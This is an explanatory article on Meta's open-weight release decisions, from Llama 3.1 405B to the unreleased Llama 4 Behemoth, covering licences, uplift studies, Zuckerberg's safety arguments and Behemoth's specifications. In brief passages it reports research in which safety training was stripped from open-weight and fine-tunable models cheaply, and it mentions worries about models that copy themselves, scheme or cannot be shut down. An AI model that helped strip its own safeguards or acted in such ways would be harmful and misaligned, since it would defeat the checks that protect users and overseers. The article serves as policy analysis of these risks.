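# Why Meta released Llama 3.1 405B openly and never released Llama 4 Behemoth

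## What an open-weight release is, and a timeline of Meta's decisions

Llama is a family of large language models (programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece) that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released between 2023 and 2025. On 23 July 2024, Meta put Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model, on the internet for anyone to download, and argued publicly that openness was the safer course. On 5 April 2025, it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model about five times larger. Meta wrote in the announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that it was "not yet releasing" Behemoth because the model was still training. As of December 2026, Meta has not released Behemoth in any form, though it has published some newer models openly and kept others closed.

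### What a developer publishes when it releases weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which is far too much for a laptop's memory but easy enough to copy and store.

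An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, usually under a licence with conditions. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and people can use it only through the developer's products or its programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model. Meta now offers both kinds. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), customers can use the model of that name through Meta's API and its coding product, but they cannot download it. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open for download, along with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

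Meta has usually called its open-weight models "open source", a term with a stricter meaning than "open-weight". An open-source licence lets people use, study, modify and share a model for any purpose, and many definitions also require the developer to publish code and training data. Llama's licences forbid certain uses, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has disputed Meta's use of the term.

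Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). The Llama 4 models are Meta's first mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In the expert layers of Llama 4 Maverick, each token passes through one expert that all tokens share and one of 128 others. As a result, only 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion parameters are active, meaning used for any one token.

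A model's total parameters largely determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters largely determine how much calculation each token takes. Maverick needs about as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B at the same numerical precision but does roughly a twenty-fourth of the calculation per token. Meta described Behemoth as having nearly two trillion total parameters, about five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and 288 billion active parameters, almost 30 per cent fewer.

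Meta also described Behemoth as a teacher model, a large model whose outputs developers use to train smaller ones in a process called distillation. For the words "The capital of France is", ordinary training supplies one correct continuation, "Paris". Distillation adds the probabilities that the teacher assigns to other possible continuations, which gives the smaller model more to learn from. Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. A developer can therefore recover part of the cost of a teacher model before anyone outside the company has used it.

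Pre-training, the long first phase of training, produces a model that continues text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, reasons and refuses. Given a question about picking locks, a model that has only been pre-trained might add three similar questions, but after post-training it will answer or decline to.

Safety decisions depend largely on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other tools. Researchers can measure it by giving two groups of novices the same task, one with the model and the internet and the other with only the internet. If both groups do equally well, the model has provided no measurable uplift on that task, even if its answers look alarming.

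### Why a developer cannot take weights back

The developer of a closed model can filter requests and answers, refuse a customer, watch for abuse, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. If the developer releases the weights, it loses nearly all of this control over the copies other people download.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can take down an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, considers this a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody stored or reposted. Similarly, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

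People can also train the safeguards away, because a model's refusals depend on its weights and further training changes them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Filters that run alongside a model offer even less protection, since the user can leave them out. Zhan and colleagues, whose work the paper also cites, removed protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, but a developer can shut down such a service.

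The most promising defence is to filter harmful material out of the data before training the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studied this approach with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering resisted later tampering more than ten times as well as defences added after training, but cautions that no current method gives a hard guarantee.

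The developer also cannot monitor what people do with a model on their own machines. Some evidence of this use comes from modified versions that users post publicly. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that people had fine-tuned many open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights can still be wise. Open weights let people who can't afford to train a large model study one, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it without sending private data to anyone. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues discuss judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, even if each one looked acceptable when its developer approved it. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications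 and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them.

Marginal risk also explains why the decision on a developer's largest model usually matters most. Publishing a model weaker than those already available changes little, because anyone with bad intentions would choose the stronger one. The most capable model might make an ability publicly available for the first time, and its release can't be undone if the tests missed something. There is little margin for error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. It also argues that a worst-case assessment has to cover versions of a model that a malicious user might create by retraining it, and observes that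 developers seldom test this.

The commercial stakes also rise with size, because the largest model is generally the most expensive to train, and publishing it lets competitors run it and build on it. But parameter count is only a rough guide to capability. Meta described Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion total parameters, as more powerful than all the previous generation of Llama models, which included Llama 3.1 405B. Behemoth was Meta's largest model and, according to Meta, its most powerful yet.

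### Llama before 2024, and the decisions since

Meta restricted access to its first model, LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the model as a way to help researchers who lacked large amounts of computing infrastructure. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. Meta granted access to the weights case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March somebody posted the weights for download over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request, and on 20 March Meta filed a takedown notice against a script on the code-sharing site GitHub that downloaded the weights from a mirror. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, under a licence that permitted many commercial uses. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), releasing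 models openly gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, while its rivals earned more revenue by selling access to closed models.

Two of the later decisions concern the company more than any single model. Meta published a safety framework, a developer's rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Meta called the first version the Frontier AI Framework and has since replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta also founded Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that took over its main model development and built the Muse models.

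| Date | Decision | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B | Open |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its first safety framework | Not applicable |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Maverick and announces Behemoth | Scout and Maverick open, Behemoth unreleased |
| May to July 2025 | Meta delays Behemoth, then reportedly stops testing it | Unreleased |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta founds MSL | Not applicable |
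| 8 April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers | Open |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Wonder, its most capable model | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark Open | Open |

Meta's position on open weights has shifted more than once. After Muse Spark came out, *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a pivot away from Meta's role as the leading US champion of open weights. Four months later, Meta released an open-weight model and said that more would follow, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.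 A general retreat from openness is therefore too simple an explanation for why Meta never released Behemoth.

### Five possible reasons for not releasing Behemoth

Meta may have held Behemoth back because it performed badly, it cost too much to run, publishing it would have helped competitors, new leaders wanted something else, or it was unsafe. More than one of these reasons could apply. Meta withheld the weights and also never sold access to the model. Competition and safety are good reasons to keep weights private, but they explain less well why a company would keep a finished model from paying customers.

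If Meta withheld Behemoth because of its performance, the public record should contain accounts of disappointing internal tests, delays while engineers tried to improve the model, and eventually a replacement that drew little on it. The explanation must also fit the scores Meta published in April 2025, which put Behemoth ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. If it is correct, either those tests were a poor guide to the model's general quality, or the standard Behemoth had to meet rose quickly.

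If running costs had kept Meta from releasing Behemoth, one would expect complaints about hardware, since Maverick fits on a single server of eight Nvidia H100 chips and a model of nearly two trillion parameters needs several. One would also expect Meta to keep using Behemoth privately as a teacher and to release the smaller models it helped train. But whoever runs a downloaded model pays to run it, so high running costs would give Meta much less reason to withhold the weights than to keep Behemoth out of its own products.

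A company worried about competitors would probably have sold access to Behemoth and kept the weights, as Meta later did with Muse Wonder. We would also expect Meta's executives to have talked about rivals copying its work, or to have attached new conditions to its promises of openness. But a statement made months after work on Behemoth stopped may describe a new policy and reveal little about the earlier decision.

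Timing is also the main test of the leadership explanation. New managers with their own team and methods may drop an inherited project whatever its scores. If that happened here, work should have stopped soon after they arrived, and the next model should have come from their team. But companies often replace the people in charge because of disappointing models, so a change of leadership can be a result of poor performance. New leaders could not have caused a delay that began before they arrived, though they could have turned it into a cancellation.

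If Meta withheld Behemoth over safety concerns, we would expect more specific evidence than for any other explanation, such as a test result near one of the framework's thresholds, a formal risk assessment, or at least staff telling reporters that they were worried. Such concerns would often lead to a closed release as well, since a developer that runs the model itself can add filters and monitoring. The lack of public statements about safety is only weak evidence against this explanation, because a company that never releases a model has little reason to publish its risk tests, and a real concern could have stayed private.

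## July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B and argues for openness

On the day it released Llama 3.1 405B, Meta published a long technical paper and an open letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The paper describes how Meta built and tested the model. In the letter, Zuckerberg explains why the company was giving the model away, and part of his safety argument relies on tests described in the paper.

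### A large model of a conventional design

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes Llama 3.1 405B as a dense model with 126 layers. The team chose a dense design over a mixture-of-experts design to keep training stable. It trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. About half the data was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent was code, and the rest was multilingual text. The finished model can process up to 128,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel.

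Pre-training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost 50 times as many as for the largest Llama 2 model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. Multiplying six by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives the team's figure. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule counts only active parameters, so Behemoth did not necessarily need five times as much computation to train.

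According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the company used more than 16,000 H100 chips to train the 405B model. At two bytes per weight, the model does not fit on a server with eight H100s, so Meta ran it across two servers and also made a compressed version that fits on one. Meta arranged for more than 25 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to offer services for the new models.

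Meta called Llama 3.1 405B the first "frontier-level" open-source model and claimed that it was competitive with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's own comparisons broadly support this. It gathered about 7,000 prompts and asked people which of two models' answers they preferred. Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. It had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trailed Claude in coding and reasoning.

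The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, provides an outside check. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* puts the model second of the 67 that the group tracked at the time of release. It has since fallen to 169th of 248. Epoch's scores for the three rivals of mid-2024 were close on most tests:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
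| Epoch's combined index | 128 | 128 | 130 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 49% | 54% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85% | 84% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 8% | No score | 18% |

Meta was therefore publishing a model about as capable as the ones its rivals sold. According to *The State of the Art Is Open*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 2 at about the same time. It scored similarly on a number of benchmarks with only 123 billion parameters, and its licence allowed non-commercial use. If Meta had kept Llama 3.1 405B closed, the public would still have had a model close to it.

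### What the licence allowed

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives users a free, worldwide right to run, copy, modify and redistribute the model, including for profit. Anyone who distributes it, or a product containing it, must pass on the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Users must also follow a policy that bans, among other things, weapons development, malware, military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure.

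A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. The limit applied only on that date, so a start-up that outgrew it later would keep its rights. The clause could require Meta's largest competitors to negotiate. Zuckerberg had explained its purpose on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024. He said cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could use Llama, but Meta wanted a share of the revenue if they resold it.

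The most important change to the licence let developers use Llama 3.1 405B to write training examples for their own models, provided that the name of any model they distributed began with "Llama". Meta's licence for Llama 3, from April 2024, had forbidden people to use the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. kemitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, compared the two licences line by line and found that Meta had deleted this ban. For many developers, the new permission was probably worth more than the weights. A small firm that could not afford to run a model of this size every day could rent it for a week and use its answers to train a cheaper one.

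If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. This is a real threat to a company with lawyers and customers, but it does little to stop an anonymous person with a copy on a private server, so the licence could not serve as a safeguard.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg's letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, begins by comparing AI to operating systems. Large technology companies once developed their own closed versions of Unix, until Linux, which anyone could modify, became cheaper, more secure and more widely supported than any of them. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones in the same way, and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

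He argued first that openness helps developers. He wrote that they want to train models of the size that suits them on their own data, and that many can't send confidential data to another company's servers. They also don't want to depend on a supplier that can change a model or its price without their consent. He estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines costs about half as much as using GPT-4o, and argued that developers would rather invest in a system likely to become the long-term standard.

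He then explained what Meta would gain. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. For Llama to become a real alternative, outsiders had to produce tools, chips and efficiency improvements for it, which they would do only if they could use it. He did not think releasing Llama would give competitors much of an advantage, since they would have models of similar quality anyway. Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, Meta also had little revenue to lose, because selling access to models was not its business. Openness had also helped Meta before. After it published its server and data-centre designs, suppliers standardised on them, which by his account saved the company billions of dollars.

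Zuckerberg argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI more widely and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also claimed that they would be safer than the alternatives.

Zuckerberg began by separating unintentional harm from intentional harm. Unintentional harm is harm that nobody running the system wants, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. He also included more extreme scenarios, such as a model that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. He thought this category covered most of the worries people have about AI. He argued that open models should be safer in this respect because many people can examine them, just as open-source software has tended to be more secure.

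Intentional harm occurs when somebody uses a model to hurt others. Zuckerberg argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, the question is whether a model helps a wrongdoer more than a search engine would. He pointed to Meta's testing before release, and added that anybody could repeat the tests on an open model.

He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to devise harms they could not have found by searching. He argued that safety would then depend on the balance of power. Governments and large institutions have far more computing power than a lone criminal, so if everybody has models of a similar generation, the institutions can run more of them and keep the criminal in check. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch people who use smaller and weaker ones.

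This reasoning does not work against a state with vast resources, so Zuckerberg treated China separately. He thought that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because its spies are good, the weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly protected. Closing the models would leave the best AI with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small businesses went without.

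### The tests behind the release

Two of Meta's studies measured uplift with human participants. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the one on cyberattacks in detail. Sixty-two Meta employees completed it, 31 with experience of offensive security and 31 technical staff without it, whom the researchers called novices. Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer using a search engine, then another hour attacking a different computer using a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers randomised which computer came first. They divided each attack into four phases: scanning the target, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control.

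The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22 per cent. Those who reached the same checkpoint in both hours were about nine minutes faster per phase with the model. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model but were slightly quicker on the ones they finished. None of the novices took full control of a computer in either hour.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value for the novices was 0.34, which means that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The p-value for the experts was 0.75.

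The null result came from 62 people, and Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they could detect only large effects and could not tell whether the novices' improvement came from the model, chance or the design. The hour with the model always came second, so participants may have benefited from practice or done worse because the session was running late. Both target computers were among the easiest on the training site that supplied them, and Meta's technical staff are not typical novices. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) reduced all this to a statement that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift". That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that there was no uplift.

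In the same paper, the researchers also had Llama 3 models attempt a ransomware attack on their own. Every attempt to exploit a weakness failed, although the researchers did not try the more elaborate prompting or software that a skilled attacker might add. In another test, models tried to trick simulated victims into compromising their own security. Human graders gave Llama 3.1 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B did best of all the models tested at exploiting flaws in very small programs, beating GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20 per cent. The researchers did not regard this as a breakthrough, because real programs are much larger.

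*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a study of chemical and biological weapons in which teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Each plan had to cover how to acquire an agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 models with web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists then scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, and the likelihood of avoiding detection and of succeeding.

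The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, even when the researchers looked separately at the 70B and 405B models, and at chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

In some ways this study was better designed than the cyber study. It had a separate control group, gave the model useful tools, and set tasks that were closer to the threat. But the paper does not report how many teams took part, what they scored, or the margin of error. The team wrote that a preliminary study had shown the sample to be large enough, but did not say what size of effect it could detect, so an outsider can't tell whether Meta ruled out a modest uplift or only a very large one. The study also ended with a written plan, so it could not show whether the model would help someone fix a failing experiment in a laboratory.

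Other evidence from 2024 supported this view. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review published that December, judged that information from publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It also cited a US national commission that had reached a similar view in January. These conclusions were about the models of that year and do not describe newer ones well. By April 2026, OpenAI was warning that AI could help people with minimal expertise create biological threats, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026).

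### Objections and replies

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, criticized Meta's safety testing in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). The group argued that Meta had apparently tested only the version with safety training. It considered this a test suited to a closed model, because users of an open model can remove that training.

This criticism is at least partly wrong about the cyber tests. Wan and colleagues gave their human participants an "unmoderated" Llama 3.1 405B, and for the phishing test they used versions without safety tuning so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The criticism is much stronger for biological weapons, the group's main concern, because Meta did not report whether it had removed the safety training for that study. If it had not, some teams may have done no better than the control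 group because the model refused to help them. Meta also published the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had no safety training for a malicious user to remove. And none of the human studies tested a model that had been trained further on material about weapons, which only open weights make easy.

Patel had raised the same problem with Zuckerberg in April. He imagined a future model that could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change, and asked how Meta could prevent this once people could undo the model's fine-tuning. Zuckerberg agreed that some people would try in bad faith to strip out the protections. He offered no technical solution, but argued that it might be just as dangerous for one institution to have an AI far more powerful than everyone else's. He was more worried about an untrustworthy government or company having such a system.

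That is a serious concern, but it supports publishing weights only up to a point, because competition among several closed developers would also prevent a monopoly. Open weights have a clear advantage over closed models because they let a university or a small country run a strong model without anybody's permission.

Patel also asked whether the balance of power would protect anyone from a biological weapon. Zuckerberg's best example was computer security, where a weak AI will struggle to break into a system that a stronger one defends. He conceded that he did not know whether everything worked that way. He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training, and acknowledged that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI that could counter them.

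I would put the difficulty in terms of what defenders have to do.

The company that runs a social network sees every message and can block an attack with software alone. If the attack is a pathogen, more computing power might speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine while the disease spreads. Zuckerberg's argument is convincing for spam and fraud, plausible for hacking and weak for biology, where a single successful attack could do the most damage.

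His point about theft also has a gap. Even if China could steal any closed model, it would have no reason to share the weights with criminals and terrorists, whereas publishing the weights gives everybody access. Zuckerberg himself says that small actors and powerful states pose different problems, and the likelihood of theft is relevant only to powerful states. It could equally be a reason for AI companies to protect their weights better. His argument does work against the narrower claim that keeping models closed would be enough to deny them to China.

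The comparison with open-source software is also imperfect. Nobody can read 405 billion numbers and correct the faulty ones, as a programmer can with lines of source code, and Meta did not release the training data. The Center for AI Policy complained that the company had disclosed only that its data came from "a variety of data sources". Still, open weights let researchers run experiments that no closed developer would permit, and users who mean well will generally install a corrected version. Scrutiny is therefore a good way to reduce accidents but a poor way to prevent misuse, because an attacker can keep the old version.

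*Meta unleashes its Llama*, published by the technology newsletter Platformer on the day of the release, accepted Zuckerberg's arguments for the models of the time, which could do little more than repeat their training data. It doubted that the same arguments would hold for systems that could reason, scheme and carry out complex plans, and that Meta might be unable to shut down after release. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, had told the newsletter that the next big advances would include solving problems in several steps and acting on a user's behalf online. In the April interview, Zuckerberg had answered this kind of worry by saying that Meta would decide again with each new model. That is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on Meta recognising a dangerous model before publishing it.

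Others questioned Meta's motives. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. Platformer observed that free models could hurt companies such as OpenAI, whose core business was selling them. Zuckerberg was open about the commercial side and devoted a section of his letter to what Meta would gain. This self-interest doesn't make his safety argument wrong, but it does mean that the policy rested partly on business conditions, which could change without any new evidence about safety.

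### When Meta would stop releasing models

The July letter set no condition under which Meta would keep a model closed. Zuckerberg had been more guarded three months earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast, while Llama 3.1 405B was still in development. He said he strongly favoured open source but had not committed to "releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

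Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He replied that any product can behave badly, and that the important question was whether Meta could mitigate the behaviour once it appeared. He compared this with social media, where the company had gradually identified 18 or 19 categories of harm and built systems to detect each one. The comparison is less reassuring for open weights, because Meta can keep improving Facebook's filters for as long as it runs the site but can't update copies of a model that others have downloaded. Zuckerberg expected to be able to keep releasing models for the foreseeable future.

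Later in the conversation, Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework, as other laboratories did, that listed specific findings that would rule out an open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk. But he wanted to focus on harms that people were already causing, such as fraud and violence, and guessed that these would remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, it had not published a threshold for judging its test results.

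In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) treated this as a shift. The emphasis had certainly changed since the 2024 letter, but his earlier reservation had already left Meta the option of not releasing models openly.

Zuckerberg also had a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would still give away a completely safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered. He explained that if outsiders found cheaper ways to run Meta's models, a 10 per cent saving on its future spending could be worth billions of dollars. But Meta had never published the code for Instagram, because it tended to open its infrastructure and keep its products. If the model became more of the product,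 deciding whether to release it would be "a trickier economic calculation", though in April 2024 he did not think this had happened yet.

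## April 2025: Meta releases two Llama 4 models and announces Behemoth

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. When Meta reported its quarterly results in January 2025, he said, "Our goal for Llama 4 is to lead," in remarks that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Zuckerberg added that a small Llama 4 model had finished pre-training and that the "larger model" was looking good.

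Llama 4 was Meta's response to a new rival in open-weight models, the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. According to VentureBeat, R1 outperformed Meta's models, reportedly cost only a few million dollars to train, and caused panic inside Meta.

### The three models

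On 5 April 2025, Meta published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. The table combines figures from Meta's announcement and its model card, the technical summary that accompanies the weights. Context length is the amount of text a model can process at once.

| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | Nearly 2 trillion |
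| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Context length | 10 million tokens | 1 million tokens | Not disclosed |
| Training data | About 40 trillion tokens | About 22 trillion tokens | More than 30 trillion tokens in the overall mixture |
| Status on 5 April 2025 | Weights released | Weights released | Still in training |

Behemoth had few experts, and each was very large. Each token therefore used about 14 per cent of Behemoth's parameters, compared with 4 per cent of Maverick's, and needed about 17 times as much computation as in Maverick.

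Meta designed the two smaller models to be cheap to run. At half a byte per weight, Scout occupies about 55 gigabytes and fits on a single H100 chip. Meta estimated that Maverick would cost between $0.19 and $0.49 per million tokens, compared with $4.38 for GPT-4o. It did not publish an estimate for Behemoth.

The licence kept the main conditions of Llama 3.1's, including the limit of 700 million monthly users and the rule about putting "Llama" in the names of derived models. Meta also added a restriction that denied rights to the Llama 4 models to people living in the European Union and companies based there, although they could use products that other firms had built with the models.

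### What Meta claimed for Behemoth

Meta called Behemoth "among the world's smartest LLMs" and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on benchmarks including MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond. VentureBeat listed Behemoth's scores on these two and on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. The table compares those scores, in percentages, with the scores of Meta's other models and two reasoning models.

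| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 95.0 | 73.7 | 82.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not given | 69.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Not given | 57.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Not given | 49.0 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 71.5 | Not given |
| OpenAI o1 | 96.4 | 75.7 | Not given |

Meta described Behemoth's results as state-of-the-art "for non-reasoning models", which excluded some of the strongest systems of the time. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that an early version of Behemoth fell behind o1, DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores above are slightly more favorable to Behemoth, which beat R1 on GPQA Diamond. VentureBeat's comparison also made Behemoth look worse than it was by setting its MMLU Pro score against the other models' scores on the easier MMLU.

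Behemoth did about 17 times as much calculation per token as Maverick, but scored only four points higher on GPQA Diamond and less than two points higher on MMLU Pro, partly because Meta had used Behemoth to help train Maverick. Behemoth was unfinished, so the gap might have grown. But on these figures, a customer who could already download Maverick would have gained little from Behemoth on this sort of question, and Behemoth would have cost far more to run.

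Scout's results only partly support Meta's claim that it was more powerful than every earlier Llama model. After post-training, Scout beat Llama 3.1 405B on both tests in the table and on a coding test, but scored slightly lower on multilingual mathematics. Before post-training, it trailed Llama 3.1 405B on all five text benchmarks that Meta reported for both models. The description fits Maverick better. Maverick scored 43.4 per cent on the coding test, compared with 27.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B.

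### What Meta promised

Meta never committed to publishing Behemoth's weights, and it gave no date for any release. The phrase "not yet releasing" implies that it meant to release the model eventually, but Meta did not specify in the announcement whether people would be able to download it, rent it, or use it only inside Meta's products. Meta did say it was excited to share more details about Behemoth while the model was "still in flight".

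Zuckerberg made bolder claims in a video he posted that day. Slashdot quoted him as calling Behemoth "already the highest performing base model in the world". "Base model" normally means a model that has not been through post-training, though he may have meant one that does not reason in steps. He said Behemoth had more than two trillion parameters, slightly above the figure in the written announcement, and that he knew of nobody training a larger model. He promised news within a month about a reasoning version of Llama 4 but set no such deadline for Behemoth.

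In the same video, Zuckerberg said that Meta's goal was to "build the world's leading AI, open source it, and make it universally accessible", VentureBeat reported. This was the closest he came to committing to release Behemoth openly. He was describing the company's direction, but Behemoth was the only Llama 4 model he presented as the best in the world, so people had good reason to expect its weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote about how Behemoth would rank "once it's released". In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* page still offered only Scout and Maverick for download and did not mention Behemoth.

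The only reason Meta gave for holding Behemoth back was that its training was unfinished. The announcement's safety section describes data filtering, tools for screening requests and answers, and an automated system that imitates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. It contains no risk results for Behemoth and does not suggest that safety affected the decision. Meta also repeated that openness was "good for developers, good for Meta, and good for the world".

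It is unclear what "still training" meant. Meta described Behemoth's post-training in the past tense, so at least one version of the model had already been through some of it. Engineers had discarded 95 per cent of the example answers for fine-tuning to keep only the best, compared with about half for the smaller models. They then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced the better answers. Meta called this "a significant challenge" that had forced it to overhaul its methods and rebuild the underlying software. The work that remained in April may therefore have been mostly post-training, with which Meta had already had difficulty before it began to delay the model.

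### Behemoth as a teacher

Meta trained Maverick alongside Behemoth, a method it called codistillation. Maverick learned from both the actual next word and Behemoth's probabilities, and Meta varied the balance between them as training went on. Doing this during Behemoth's own pre-training saved computation. At two operations per active parameter, each of Behemoth's predictions took about 576 billion operations, whereas training Maverick on the same token took only about 102 billion. Running Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would have taken more than five times as much computation as training Maverick, and about a third as much as training Llama 3.1 405B. For most of the data, Meta instead used predictions that Behemoth was already making, and it ran Behemoth again only for data added later. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation,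 but it did not publish results for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, so nobody outside the company can tell how much Behemoth contributed.

### How much computation Behemoth took

Behemoth's estimated training compute is 6 × 288 billion active parameters × 30 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The same rule of thumb reproduces Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B.

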